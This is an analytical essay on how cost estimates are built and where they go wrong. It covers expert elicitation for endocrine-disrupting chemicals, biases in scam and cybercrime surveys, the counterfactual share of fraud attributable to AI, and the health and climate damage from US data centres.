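The relative risk was known for the heaters, but often nobody is sure that the suspected cause has any effect. Trasande, Zoeller and colleagues (2015) faced this problem in *Estimating Burden and Disease Costs of Exposure to Endocrine-Disrupting Chemicals*, which estimates what chemicals that interfere with hormones cost the European Union. These chemicals occur in pesticides, plastics and flame retardants. The baseline was a Europe in which exposure had fallen to the "lowest feasible concentrations". They mostly left out chemicals that Europe had already banned, because regulating those further could achieve little.

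The team estimated the probability that each chemical causes each disease through **expert elicitation**, a structured way of asking specialists for numbers where no data exist. Panels of four to eight scientists met in Paris for two days in April 2014. They graded the quality of the human evidence from very low to high and the laboratory evidence from weak to strong, and a grid converted each pair of grades into a probability. For example, low-quality human evidence with strong laboratory evidence gave 40 to 69 per cent. Panellists answered anonymously, read a summary of their colleagues' reasons and revised their answers over at least three rounds.

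The team then worked out what each of 13 links would cost if it were real, and ran 1,000 simulations. Each simulation randomly included or left out each link according to its probability of being real, so a link with an 80 per cent probability added nothing in about a fifth of the runs. The median cost was €157 billion a year, or 1.23 per cent of the EU's gross domestic product. Results ranged from €2.5 billion to €239 billion.

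If all 13 links were real, they would cost €191 billion, of which €146 billion comes from one link, between mothers' exposure to organophosphate pesticides and lower IQ and intellectual disability in their children. The panel gave that link a probability of 70 to 100 per cent. When Trasande and colleagues used the bottom of every probability range, the median fell to €109 billion, a difference they called modest. But the median is a poor test of the organophosphate probability, because at 70 per cent that link is still present in most runs, including the middle one. If its probability fell below 50 per cent, the middle run would probably leave it out, and the other 12 links would cost only about €45 billion on the central estimates, even if all were real.

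The published criticism focuses on those probabilities. *Human cost burden of exposure to endocrine disrupting chemicals* (2017), a review by the consultant Gregory Bond and the toxicologist Daniel Dietrich, calls the costs "highly speculative". In slides on the review, Bond and Dietrich object that the steering committee appointed itself, chose panellists who shared its views and never described how it searched the literature. They also argue that the human evidence should be graded low or very low on the medical scale that the committee had adapted. On the committee's grid, that would cut the organophosphate probability to 40–69 per cent or 20–39 per cent, and the median could fall sharply.

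They are less convincing when they argue that the panels should not have costed any link with a probability below 66 per cent. Leaving out a link with a 50 per cent chance of being real treats it as certainly false. Weighting its cost by the probability is more reasonable, provided the probability is sound.

Members of the team answered other critics in letters. They pointed out that two long-running studies of mothers and children had found consistent links between organophosphates and IQ, even after the researchers allowed for other pollutants. They called their total an underestimate because it covered fewer than 5 per cent of endocrine disruptors and left out suffering. They also stressed that at least one link was more than 99 per cent likely to be real. That last argument is weaker than it sounds, because it assumes that the links are independent and would hold even if the only real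 one were between a residue of the pesticide DDT and childhood obesity, which costs about €25 million.

The exchange became bitter. Bond and Dietrich (2017) wrote to a journal that a related estimate, of €4.51 billion a year for diabetes, did not meet standards of good scientific practice. The reply by Trasande, Lind and colleagues (2017) was titled *Dismissing manufactured uncertainties, limitations and competing interpretations about chemical exposures and diabetes*. Each side has reasons to question the other's independence. Bond and Dietrich describe the committee members as active advocates on the issue, while National Geographic's *Chemical Exposure Linked to Billions in Health Care Costs* (2015) identifies Dietrich as a former adviser to a group funded by the chemical industry. Richard Sharpe, who studies male reproductive health at the University of Edinburgh, saw the appeal of putting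 uncertainty into a form politicians could understand, but said in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to series of studies reporting estimated cost to the EU* that he was uncomfortable with the approach.

A US estimate of $340 billion a year and a Canadian estimate, in *Exposure to Endocrine Disrupting Chemicals in Canada*, later relied on the same probabilities. Neither independently confirms the European total, because an error in the panels' grades would affect all three.

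### What the fraudster would have done otherwise

Even when investigators can show that a fraudster drafted his messages with a language model, a program that writes text on request, the share of the victims' loss due to AI depends on what he would have done without the model. The share is zero if he would have written much the same messages himself, and 100% if he couldn't have approached those victims at all because he doesn't speak their language. He might also have sent fewer messages, bought a ready-made script or taken up a different crime.

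Epidemiologists have terms for this difference. *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* describes how Sander Greenland and James Robins distinguished etiologic cases, in which an exposure played some part, from excess cases, which would not have occurred without it. A case whose police file mentions AI is something like an etiologic case. An estimate of the harm AI adds has to count the excess cases, and there may be far fewer of them.

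The share of a loss attributed to AI also depends on which world the estimator uses for comparison. AI may account for a large part of the loss if that world has no language models, but for almost none if a single company's model refuses to help, because the fraudster can download another. Case files record only what the fraudster did, so any figure for AI's share needs other evidence, such as how much the same gangs stole before they had the tool.

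## Scaling up from surveys and complaints

An estimator who wants a national total almost never has a list of every victim. Most start with a survey or a set of complaints and scale it up, as McAfee's staff did when they turned a survey of companies into $1 trillion. For a survey of individuals, the calculation is usually:

**Total loss = (losses that respondents claim ÷ number of respondents) × population**

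*Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) shows how much a single answer can add to a national estimate. If 1,000 respondents represent 200 million people, each one stands for 200,000, so every dollar claimed adds $200,000 to the total. One person who claims to have lost $50,000 adds $10 billion. One who claims to have lost $7,500 to phishing, where criminals trick people into revealing passwords or card details, adds $1.5 billion, usually without anyone checking the claim.

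Such errors have happened in careful official surveys. In a 1983 Federal Reserve survey, one household's wrongly recorded answer added $1 trillion, or 10 per cent, to the estimate of American household wealth. In 2006, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) surveyed almost 5,000 people about identity theft and threw out two answers that would have added $37.3 billion to its estimate. One of them was apparently a claim of $999,999 for stolen intellectual property.

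The FTC's estimate of identity theft losses fell from $47 billion in 2004 to $15.6 billion in 2006, then rose to $54 billion two years later. The 2006 figure excludes two people's survey answers, which would have raised it to $52.9 billion and eliminated the drop. The staff were probably right to exclude them, but a drop that depends on two answers isn't good evidence that national losses fell.

### Why the errors tend to push upward

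Someone who lost $500 can understate the loss by at most $500, but can overstate it by any amount. So the errors don't cancel, even if as many people understate their losses as overstate them.

Florêncio and Herley illustrate this with surveys of sexual behaviour, where the truth is partly known. On average, men report three to nine times as many female partners as women report male partners, although the two averages must be equal in a closed population with as many men as women. The sociologist Martina Morris found that the gap almost vanishes among the 90 per cent of respondents who report fewer than 20 partners. Most of it comes from a few men who claim 100 or more. If a man who claims 100 partners really had 50, 16 men with a typical number of partners would each have to report half their true figure to cancel his exaggeration.

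Cybercrime surveys have no second group whose answers can be used to check the respondents' answers, and respondents may overstate their losses for several reasons. Some are angry, and some count a dispute with an online shop as fraud. Others report their guess at what the thief got rather than what they lost themselves. In the 2006 FTC survey, victims' median estimate of the thief's takings was $500, while their median out-of-pocket loss was zero. The two amounts can differ because someone else, such as a bank, may bear the loss.

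Survey estimates can also be too low, contrary to Florêncio and Herley's claim that the bias is always upward. Victims who are ashamed may not report their losses, and a small sample often misses the largest losses. Suppose one person in 10,000 loses $1 million and nobody else loses anything. In a population of 200 million, the true total is $20 billion. About 90 per cent of surveys of 1,000 people would include no victim and give an estimate of zero. Most of the rest would include one victim and give an estimate of $200 billion. The average over many surveys would be correct, but no single survey would come close. A company that wants publicity also has little reason to publish an estimate of zero.

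### Too few victims, and the wrong ones

The estimated share of victims can also be wrong, because victims may be more willing than others to answer a survey about crime. Suppose researchers contact 100,000 people, of whom 2 per cent are victims. If half of the victims reply but only a tenth of everyone else does, the researchers hear from 1,000 victims and 9,800 others. They would conclude that 9.3 per cent of people are victims, nearly five times the true rate. When a crime is rare, the estimated rate is roughly the true rate multiplied by the victims' response rate and divided by everyone else's. This **response bias** can also make the estimate too low if embarrassed victims refuse to take part.

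Florêncio and Herley suspected this bias in a 2007 phishing survey by the research company Gartner, which found about ten times as many victims as three estimates made without surveys. One of the three estimates was their own, so they weren't neutral, but separate teams made the other two.

A larger sample doesn't remove response bias or liars. If 1 per cent of people are victims and another 1 per cent habitually make things up, up to half of the reported losses could be invented, however many people take part.

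Surveys of rare crimes also produce few useful answers. If a crime affects 2 per cent of people, a survey of 1,000 finds about 20 victims, and its estimate of losses is based only on their answers. Cybercrime losses are **heavy-tailed**, meaning that a few victims account for most of the total. If losses are as concentrated as American household wealth, the top 5 per cent of victims bear 48 per cent of them. In a sample of 20 victims, that is one person, whose answer supplies about half of the national estimate. In a survey of 4,000 people by the research company Javelin, the phishing results seem to have depended on about three victims.

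### When to reject a survey

Florêncio and Herley propose ignoring any survey that doesn't disclose its method, and any estimate that comes without a median or some other measure of how concentrated the losses are. One enormous claim can multiply the mean, which is the total loss divided by the number of victims, but it barely changes the median, which is the middle loss when all losses are put in order. Dividing the mean by the median therefore gives a rough measure of concentration.

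That ratio is about 4 for American household wealth. They argue that an ordinary random sample is inadequate at that level, and that the necessary sample becomes impractically large above it. Most of the surveys they examined didn't publish a median.

More recent surveys can fail the same test. Gallup's *Americans Lost an Estimated $68 Billion to Scams in 2025* (2026) describes a poll of more than 5,100 adults, of whom about 300 (5.8 per cent) had been victims that year. Dividing $68 billion by the estimated 15 million victims nationwide gives a mean of about $4,500, nine times the median.

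| Data | Median loss | Mean loss | Mean ÷ median |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC identity theft survey, 2006 | $500 | $1,876 | 3.8 |
| Gartner phishing survey, 2007 | $200 | $857 | 4.3 |
| Internet crime complaints referred to US police | $575 | $5,580 | 9.7 |
| Gallup scam survey, 2025 | $500 | about $4,500 | about 9 |

A high ratio shows that the total depends on a handful of answers. Those answers may be honest, since some people do lose their life savings. A low ratio doesn't guarantee that the total is reliable, because a survey that happened to miss everyone with a large loss would also have a low ratio.

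Better survey designs deliberately sample extreme cases. For a later wealth survey, the Federal Reserve's researchers sampled 3,824 households at random and another 438 from two very rich groups, with median wealth of about $50 million and $300 million. They also worked hard to reduce refusals among the rich. Because the survey includes many rich households, each one represents relatively few others, so a single mistake distorts the estimate less. A fraud survey could similarly interview people whose banks or police forces have recorded large losses, though it would still miss victims who had told no one.

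Checking the largest answers one by one also helps, as the FTC's two discarded claims show. Surveying more people works for common crimes but quickly becomes impractical for rare ones. The US Justice Department surveyed 56,480 people about identity theft in 2008, and only about 0.2 per cent of them had responded to a phishing message or call. Florêncio and Herley calculated that the department would have needed more than a million respondents to measure phishing as accurately as card fraud.

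### Complaints and the missing victims

Complaint data undercount victims because most never file a complaint. Those who do file describe a particular event, often with a company name and a payment that an investigator can check. The amounts are still self-reported, but they aren't scaled up to a whole population as survey answers are, so an exaggeration of $50,000 adds only $50,000 to the raw total.

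Americans reported losing about $12.8 billion to fraud in 2024, according to the FTC's *Protecting Older Consumers 2024–2025* (2025). To estimate total losses, including unreported ones, the agency's staff multiplied reported losses by an **under-reporting multiplier**, which is 1 divided by the share of losses that victims report. If victims report 5 per cent of losses, the multiplier is 20.

The rates come from a study by Devesh Raval, an FTC economist. He took lists of customers from nine companies that the agency had pursued in court and checked how many of those customers had complained. Where the average loss was under $1,000, 2.0 per cent had. Where it was higher, 6.7 per cent had. These rates give multipliers of 50 and about 15. Reported losses under $1,000 came to $154 million and larger ones to $12.6 billion:

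**$154 million ÷ 0.02 + $12.6 billion ÷ 0.067 ≈ $196 billion**

None of the nine cases had an average loss of $10,000 or more. Yet losses of at least that size made up 93 per cent of the money reported in 2024, and they account for about $176 billion of the upper total. The FTC therefore made a second calculation that assumed everyone who lost $10,000 or more had complained, and the total fell to $31.3 billion. In the table below, the rows between the two totals use the FTC's inputs with other reporting rates.

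| Assumed reporting rate for losses of $10,000 or more | Total fraud losses, 2024 |
|---|---|
| 100 per cent (FTC's lower estimate) | $31.3 billion |
| 50 per cent | $43.1 billion |
| 20 per cent | $78.5 billion |
| 6.7 per cent (FTC's upper estimate) | $195.9 billion |

The total varies more than sixfold depending on how often people are assumed to report large losses. The lower estimate is almost certainly too low, because some people who lose their savings tell nobody. The upper estimate is probably too high, because people who lose $200,000 seem more likely to complain than people who lose $2,000. Raval's reporting rates could also be wrong for smaller losses. If the FTC tends to sue companies that attract many complaints, victims of other companies report less often than those rates suggest, and the multipliers should be larger.

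Gallup's survey allows a rough check, because its respondents said they had reported 13 per cent of scams to the FTC or federal law enforcement. If victims had also reported 13 per cent of the money they lost, $68 billion in losses would have led to reports of about $9 billion. But the FTC received reports of $15.9 billion in losses for 2025, according to AARP (2026), the American organisation for older people. Either victims report large losses more often than small ones, or Gallup's 300 victims included too few people with very large losses, or both.

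AARP also notes that the FTC's data overlap with the FBI's, so adding the two agencies' totals would count some complaints twice. Multipliers are even less certain for narrow categories, such as the FBI's complaints that mention AI, because victims may not know which tools a criminal used.

People cite the upper estimate more often than the lower one. In an essay in the 2025 report of the Global Anti-Scam Alliance (GASA), a non-profit backed by banks and technology companies, an executive at the bank JPMorganChase cites the FTC for losses of "as much as $158 billion per year". Another contributor, from the Aspen Institute, writes that cutting fraud by a quarter would deny criminals nearly $40 billion. That is a quarter of $158 billion, and the contributor does not mention a lower figure.

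### The world total that fell by more than half

GASA's surveys show how much a total can move when the method changes. *International Scammers Steal Over $1 Trillion in 12 Months* (2024) put worldwide losses at $1.03 trillion, based on a survey of 58,329 people. The *Global State of Scams 2025 Report* (2025) put them at $442 billion, 57 per cent less.

The trade site Commsrisk's *Global Scam Losses Fell 57%* complained that GASA had publicised the trillion everywhere, hardly mentioned the fall and offered no explanation for it. The last charge is unfair. A methodology note near the end of the 2025 report lists three changes:

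- Staff removed at least the top 2 per cent of reported amounts in every country, and 5 per cent in some.
- A new polling company set quotas for age, gender and region.
- The total covered only the 42 markets surveyed, whereas earlier reports had extrapolated to the whole world.

GASA didn't publish how much each change contributed, and nobody can separate their effects without the individual answers. A rough calculation suggests that together they could explain the entire fall, even if actual scams didn't decline. About 70 per cent of the world's people live in the 42 markets. If losses per person were similar elsewhere, leaving out the other 30 per cent would cut $1.03 trillion to about $720 billion. If losses were as concentrated as American wealth, removing the top 2 per cent of victims would then cut the remainder by 39 per cent, to about $440 billion. Both assumptions are crude, so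 the close match with GASA's new figure is partly luck.

GASA explains that the 5 per cent rule meant removing up to 50 respondents in a country. In a typical national sample of 1,000, perhaps 230 people had lost money, so the rule could have removed about a fifth of the victims. Some of them were surely exaggerating, but others had probably lost very large sums, and a fixed percentage doesn't distinguish between the two.

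Large losses account for too much of the total to be deleted by rule. In 2024 complaints to the FTC from people aged 60 and over, losses above $100,000 made up 5 per cent of the loss reports and 68 per cent of the money reported lost.

GASA changed its method again in 2026, and its *Measuring What Matters* describes the new steps. Respondents first say whether they encountered a scammer, then whether they interacted with one, and then whether they lost money. They choose a range for the loss before giving an exact amount, and those with larger losses have to confirm their answers. Staff drop answers that contradict each other. They also drop losses above a household's annual income unless the respondent reports a resulting debt or explains the loss convincingly.

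These checks deal with exaggeration much better than a fixed cut does, but they also seem to have changed who counts as a victim. GASA's *Global State of Scams* (2026) reports that 9 per cent of adults lost money, down from 23 per cent a year earlier, although about as many had encountered a scam. News Wire's *New Zealand scam losses put at $503.5 million by Netsafe* (2026) reports that the country's estimated losses fell from NZ$3 billion to NZ$503.5 million while exposure to scams hardly changed; the new estimate is based on 90 answers.

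GASA still multiplies the mean loss by the number of victims, so small samples remain a problem. Its worked example for France scales 129 victims among 2,410 respondents up to 2,901,896 adults, then multiplies by an average loss of €1,573 to get €4,654,687,678. The correct product is about €4.565 billion, so someone seems to have swapped two digits, which added about €90 million. That error is small compared with the uncertainty from having only 129 victims, which is too large to justify giving an estimate to the last euro.

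Two surveys with similar totals may not confirm each other. GASA's 2025 report put American losses at $64.8 billion, within 5 per cent of Gallup's $68 billion for a slightly later period. But GASA estimated that 59.6 million victims lost $1,087 each on average, while Gallup estimated that 15 million lost about $4,500 each. If GASA is right about the number of victims and Gallup about the average loss, Americans lost roughly $270 billion. If Gallup is right about the number of victims and GASA about the average loss, they lost about $16 billion.

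### The same problem with benefits

Estimates of what a technology is worth to people often use the same arithmetic. A 2026 survey from Stanford University used the mean answer to estimate that generative AI was worth $172 billion to Americans. Using the median gives about $16 billion. The first figure is nearly 11 times the second, a higher ratio than any in the table of fraud data.

Surveys of this kind typically ask how much money people would want to give up a service. The answers can't be negative if people are free not to use it, but they have no upper limit, because people can ask for more than they earn. If 1,000 respondents represented 100 million users, one who asked for $100,000 would add $10 billion to the total. The answers are also harder to check than fraud losses, because the value of a chatbot to its user doesn't appear on a bank statement.

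Multiplying the median answer by the number of users doesn't give the total value they reported, even though the median may seem like the cautious choice. Suppose nine people would give up AI for $10 each and the tenth, a programmer who depends on it for her work, would want $1,000. Together they value it at $1,090, which is ten times the mean of $109. Ten times the median is only $100. If the programmer's answer is accurate, the mean gives the correct total and the median leaves out about nine-tenths of it.

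Actual fraud complaints show the same thing. In 2024, Americans aged 60 and over filed 109,580 reports of losing money, with a median loss of $900. Multiplying the two gives about $99 million, but the reported losses totaled nearly $2.4 billion.

The mean is the right statistic for estimating a total if the largest answers are genuine and the sample contains enough of them. The median better describes a typical person. When nobody can verify the largest answers, as with the value of AI, the most useful figure to publish beside the mean is the share of the total that comes from the top 1 per cent of respondents. A fair comparison of benefits and harms also has to treat the largest answers on both sides the same way. Comparing the mean-based estimate of $172 billion in benefits with a fraud total that excludes the largest claims, as GASA's did in 2025, would bias the result in favour of AI.

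## Turning pollution into dollars, with data centres as the worked case

Economists calculate the harm from power station pollution step by step, because no survey can record it and no doctor can tell whether pollution caused a particular fatal heart attack. They start with electricity use and work out the emissions, the resulting concentrations in the air, the number of people exposed, the extra deaths and finally the dollar value of the harm. Muller did this for US data centres, which in 2025 used 251 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity, or 251 million megawatt-hours (MWh), between 5 and 6 per cent of US generation. He estimated the total harm at $24.6 billion, with $20.0 billion from greenhouse gases and $4.6 billion from local air pollution.

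### From electricity to deaths

Muller calculated each facility's electricity use as

**MWh per year = (kilowatts of computing equipment ÷ 1,000) × PUE × 8,760 × load factor**

PUE is the facility's total power divided by the power of its computing equipment, so it accounts for cooling and other overheads. The load factor is the fraction of capacity in use, which he set at 55 per cent. Over the 8,760 hours in a year, a hypothetical data centre with 40 megawatts of equipment and a PUE of 1.3 would use 40 × 1.3 × 8,760 × 0.55 ≈ 250,000 MWh, about a thousandth of the national total.

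He then multiplied each facility's electricity by the average emissions per MWh of all the power stations in its grid region, including nuclear plants and wind farms that emit nothing. He could price carbon dioxide at this point, because a tonne does the same damage wherever it comes from. Local pollutants need more steps, starting with an estimate of how much they raise the concentration of fine particles in each county. This estimate comes from AP4, the latest in a family of models that Muller has worked on since 2007. Power stations emit some of these particles directly, and others form in the air from gases such as sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides.

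A **concentration-response function**, a formula from health studies, then links the change in pollution to a change in deaths:

**Extra deaths = population × baseline death rate × (1 − 1 ÷ exp(β × ΔPM))**

Muller applied this formula to each age group in each county. The baseline death rate is the group's usual risk of dying in a year. ΔPM is the added concentration of fine particles, in micrograms per cubic metre of air. The term exp is the exponential function, and β is how steeply the risk of death rises with pollution. Researchers estimate β by following large groups of people for years and comparing death rates in cleaner and dirtier places.

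Suppose a county has a million people, 1 per cent of whom die each year, and β is 0.006, so 10 extra micrograms raise the death rate by about 6 per cent. If data centres add 0.1 micrograms, the formula gives 1,000,000 × 0.01 × (1 − 1 ÷ exp(0.0006)) ≈ 6 extra deaths a year. The part in brackets is the population attributable fraction when everyone is exposed to the risk. For changes this small, doubling the added pollution or the population doubles the extra deaths.

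Health damage therefore depends heavily on location. In *The Unpaid Toll*, a study of the health costs of AI, Han, Wu and colleagues (2024) estimated that a chip factory in Arizona causes $26–39 million of health damage a year, and that the same factory in Ohio would cause $94–156 million. Most of the increase would come from its electricity supply.

Muller counted deaths but not illnesses, to avoid double counting. This leaves out some harm, but probably not much, because earlier studies found that deaths make up the vast majority of the damage from local air pollution.

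### What a small risk of death is worth

Muller valued each death at $10 million, which the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) formerly used as its preferred value of a statistical life. Such values come partly from studies of wages. If 10,000 workers each accept an extra $1,000 a year for a job with an extra 1-in-10,000 annual risk of death, one extra death is expected among them each year, and together they receive an extra $10 million. Other studies use surveys of what people would pay for a slightly lower risk of death. The EPA's figure combined both kinds of study.

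The dollar value placed on a death describes how people trade money against small risks before anyone knows who will die. Many people object that no sum could compensate for a death, but the value doesn't measure that. A more damaging objection is that workers may not know the risks of their jobs, or may have no safer job to go to. People who mind danger least are also the most likely to take dangerous work. Economists try to separate the effect of risk on wages from the effects of skill and industry, but they can't observe everything that differs between jobs.

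Surveys can reach people who don't do dangerous work, but respondents don't have to pay the amounts they state. They often offer similar amounts for very different reductions in risk. Paying $500 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk implies a value of $5 million, but paying the same amount to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk implies $50 million. Careful researchers test for this problem and give less weight to surveys that fail the test.

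The sharpest disagreement is about age. Pollution mostly kills old people, whereas wage studies cover people of working age. If a typical victim loses eight years of life and each year is worth $250,000, figures chosen here for illustration, a death is valued at $2 million and Muller's estimate of local damage falls from $4.6 billion to $0.9 billion. Defenders of a single value reply that people with fewer years left don't necessarily care proportionately less about losing them. Muller also applied the same value at every income. Otherwise, the estimated damage from the same pollution would be lower in poor neighbourhoods, where people can't afford to pay as much to avoid it.

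### The price of a tonne of carbon

The **social cost of carbon** is the present value of the damage done by emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. Economists run a model of the climate and the economy twice, once with an extra tonne, and compare the warming in each future year. From the extra warming, they estimate the additional deaths, crop losses, flooding and other damage. They put a dollar value on this damage and convert it to today's money with a discount rate, the percentage by which a dollar counts for less with each year of delay.

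Small changes in the discount rate matter because the damage lasts for centuries. A loss of $1,000 in 100 years is worth $138 today at 2 per cent and $52 at 3 per cent. Muller's default of about $190 a tonne comes from the EPA, which estimated it in 2023 using a rate of about 2 per cent. The EPA also estimated $120 at 2.5 per cent and $340 at 1.5 per cent. His alternative of about $50 is an official value from 2021, calculated with older models and a rate of 3 per cent.

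The argument for a higher discount rate is that money invested today would grow, and that people in the next century will probably be richer and better able to bear a loss. The argument against it is that nobody is setting that money aside for them, and that a death in 2125 seems no less bad than one now. Both arguments have some force, and economists have not agreed on a rate.

The damage estimates are also open to dispute because they extend to temperatures that no modern economy has experienced. Muller acknowledges "deep structural uncertainty". Some critics conclude that the number is too uncertain to use. Its defenders reply that leaving it out means pricing a tonne at zero. Others object to counting damage abroad in a national decision. But if every country ignored foreign damage, nearly all the harm from each country's emissions would go uncounted.

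### What drives the $10–33 billion range

Dividing $20.0 billion by $190 gives about 105 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, which would cost $5.3 billion at $50 a tonne. Muller's published range of $10–33 billion comes from changing one input at a time in this way. The last two rows of the table use his emissions with the EPA's higher carbon value.

| Inputs | Greenhouse gases | Local pollution | Total |
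|---|---|---|---|
| Muller's default | $20.0 billion | $4.6 billion | $24.6 billion |
| Carbon at $50 a tonne | $5.3 billion | $4.6 billion | $9.9 billion |
| Load factor of 75 per cent | $27.3 billion | $6.3 billion | $33.6 billion |
| Steeper mortality function | $20.0 billion | $10.7 billion | $30.7 billion |
| Carbon at $340 a tonne | $35.8 billion | $4.6 billion | $40.4 billion |
| Carbon at $340 and steeper mortality function | $35.8 billion | $10.7 billion | $46.5 billion |

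The carbon price has by far the largest effect on the total. The mortality function matters less, but replacing Muller's default, which comes from a long-running American Cancer Society study, with one from the Harvard Six Cities study more than doubles the local part. The Six Cities study found a steeper relationship between particles and deaths.

His upper figure of $33 billion comes from the least plausible of the three changes, the one to the load factor. S&P Global, which supplied the data on facilities, suggests a load factor of 50 to 60 per cent, which gives a total of only $22.4 billion to $26.8 billion. But his range doesn't account for a lower discount rate or several unfavourable inputs at once, so the total could exceed $33 billion.

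### Average or marginal emissions

Muller used average emissions, assigning data centres a proportional share of the pollution from every power station in their region. But when a new data centre opens, a gas or coal plant generally has to supply the extra power in the short run, because nuclear plants usually run at full output already and wind farms depend on the weather.

Suppose a region gets 50 MWh an hour from nuclear plants and 50 from gas plants that emit 0.4 tonnes per MWh. It emits 20 tonnes an hour, an average of 0.2 tonnes per MWh. A new data centre then needs 10 MWh an hour, and the gas plants supply all of it. This adds 4 tonnes an hour, but the data centre's share at the new average rate is only 2.2 tonnes. The 4 tonnes are the marginal emissions, the change caused by the extra demand. Applying the marginal rate to every user would also be wrong, because it would assign 44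 tonnes to a region that emits 24.

Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid (2026), in *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers*, argue that marginal rates are better than average rates for measuring emissions from growth in data-centre demand. Holland, Kotchen and colleagues (2022), in *Why marginal CO2 emissions are not decreasing for US electricity*, found that marginal emissions were not falling even though average emissions were. Researchers accounting for emissions from existing demand have reason to prefer average rates, because these add up to what the power stations actually emitted. In a test-system study cited in *One number per hour is not enough* (2026), marginal rates assigned users more than twice the emissions that the system produced.

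Marginal rates also describe the effect of small changes, but US data centres are a large load. *One number per hour is not enough* reports that on PJM, the grid that serves Virginia, the marginal rate misstated the effect of a one-gigawatt change in data-centre demand in 60 to 83 per cent of hours. Over several years, demand also affects which power stations companies build or close. *AI Data Centers and Power System Sustainability* (2026) cites an International Energy Agency scenario in which renewables provide about 45 per cent of the extra supply for data centres up to 2035, but gas generation for them also grows by 220–285 TWh.

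Using marginal rates could raise or lower Muller's total. He estimates 105 million tonnes for 251 TWh, or 0.42 tonnes per MWh, and Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid list about 0.40 for gas and 0.95 for coal. If gas plants supplied all the electricity, the greenhouse damage would be about $19 billion, slightly less than his estimate, and the local damage would probably fall because gas contains almost no sulphur. If coal plants supplied a third and gas the rest, the greenhouse damage would be about $28 billion. The EPA has published marginal rates by region for 2007 to 2023, so someone could calculate a short-run version with public data.

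Muller's average-based estimate assigns data centres a share of the grid's pollution. It doesn't measure how much pollution would disappear without them, which would require a counterfactual baseline for the whole grid.

### AI's share and AI's gains

Muller's figure of $3.7 billion for AI depends on the estimate that AI uses roughly 15 per cent of data centres' energy. Each percentage point adds about $246 million, so a share of 30 per cent would give $7.4 billion. The calculation assumes that AI runs on electricity as dirty as the average for all data centres, although AI facilities may be concentrated in particular regions.

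In Muller's table, the 121 cryptocurrency mines in the total use a fifth of the electricity and cause 21 per cent of the damage, though his text gives the figure as a quarter. If the 15 per cent describes only the other data centres, AI's part is about $2.9 billion. Muller says the share still can't be determined precisely. AI's share of the energy also doesn't exactly match the share of damage attributable to it, because some of the servers running AI would otherwise be doing other work.

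He then compared the $3.7 billion with possible increases in US gross domestic product (GDP). It equals about 1 per cent of the gain if AI raises GDP by 1 per cent, and 12 per cent of the gain if AI raises GDP by 0.1 per cent, or about $30 billion. Pollution from electricity alone is therefore unlikely to outweigh AI's economic benefits if either gain arrives.

That conclusion is narrow. Muller assumed the gains rather than measuring them, and he left out every other harm from AI. Extra GDP isn't all net benefit either, because producing it takes labour and equipment that could have been used elsewhere. His comparison between states has a similar problem. North Dakota's data centres cause $665 million of damage, more than five times what the data-processing industry adds to the state's GDP. But most of that damage falls outside the state, and the GDP figure excludes benefits to customers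 elsewhere.

### Why Han and colleagues reach $20 billion

Han and colleagues project that US data centres could cause more than $20 billion a year in health costs by 2028, over four times Muller's estimate of $4.6 billion for local pollution. An earlier version of their paper projected this for 2030. They used COBRA, an EPA screening model that covers illnesses as well as deaths, and they included diesel backup generators. Like Muller, they used average emissions from the grid.

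| | Muller, 2025 | Han, 2023 | Han, 2028, low growth | Han, 2028, high growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 251 TWh | 176 TWh | 325 TWh | 580 TWh |
| Deaths from grid electricity | about 460 | 401 | 650 | 1,165 |
| Health cost of grid electricity | $4.6 billion | $6.2 billion | $10.8 billion | $19.3 billion |
| Health cost of backup generators | not counted | $0.5 billion | $0.9 billion | $1.6 billion |
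| Grid health cost per MWh | $18 | $35 | $33 | $33 |

Muller's paper doesn't give a death count. The 460 in the table is his local damage divided by $10 million.

Most of the gap between $4.6 billion and $20.9 billion comes from growth in electricity use. In the high scenario, data centres use 2.31 times as much electricity as Muller found in 2025. Each MWh from the grid also costs 1.82 times as much in health damage, and backup generators raise the total by a further factor of 1.08. Multiplied together, these factors give about 4.5, which accounts for the whole gap.

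Electricity use would have to grow by about 32 per cent a year from Muller's 2025 figure to reach 580 TWh by 2028. Building every planned facility in his data would bring the total to only 461 TWh, although companies may have announced more since. The low scenario needs growth of about 9 per cent a year and gives a health cost of $11.7 billion, so the headline figure depends heavily on the choice of scenario.

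Han and colleagues' cost per MWh is higher than Muller's mainly because their health cost per death is higher. Their high scenario has only 10 per cent more deaths per TWh than Muller's estimate, but its health cost, including illness, comes to $16.6 million per death. If deaths account for the vast majority of the damage, illness can't explain the whole difference in cost per death, so COBRA probably also uses a higher value of a statistical life than Muller does. If Muller's $10 million per death was the value before he adjusted it for inflation, his death count would be below 460 and deaths would explain more of the gap in cost per MWh.

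Muller mainly criticises the earlier work for using 2023 electricity data broken down only by state. Han and colleagues acknowledge that COBRA's emissions data reflect regulations as of May 2018, and they call their results a first-order approximation. According to ERM's *Benchmarking Air Emissions of the 100 Largest Electric Power Producers* (2025), the power sector's sulphur dioxide emissions fell by 28 per cent from 2022 to 2024 and its nitrogen oxide emissions by 12 per cent. An older baseline could therefore overstate deaths per MWh.

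Another possible objection, based on technology companies' own accounts, is that both estimates ignore the clean power these companies buy. Under market-based accounting, a company can subtract these purchases from its reported emissions even if its servers run on a grid powered largely by gas and coal. Internet Policy Review's *Not greenwashing, but still…* calculates that Microsoft's 2024 emissions would be about 25.2 million tonnes, not the reported 15.5 million, if the company used local grid emissions and counted its full supply chain. Clean power purchases should count if they led to a wind farm that would not otherwise exist. If the wind farm was already running, buying its certificates changes who can claim the clean power without reducing emissions from power stations.

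Press coverage has blurred the difference between the two studies. In Fortune, *Data centers are dealing hidden damage to environmental and public health* (Bove, 2026) refers to Muller's total as "the $25 billion in health costs". This makes it look comparable with Han and colleagues' $20 billion, but only Muller's $4.6 billion figure measures the same kind of harm.

### Checking each link

Other researchers can check a pollution estimate one step at a time because each step produces a physical quantity that they can measure or calculate separately. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (Guidi, Dominici and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 403 of the largest US facilities, on a list validated with satellite images, used 68–99 TWh of electricity in the year to April 2025, with a central estimate of 82 TWh. Muller estimates that 432 such facilities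 used 103 TWh in 2025. The two estimates agree fairly well, given that Muller's covers a later period and more facilities.

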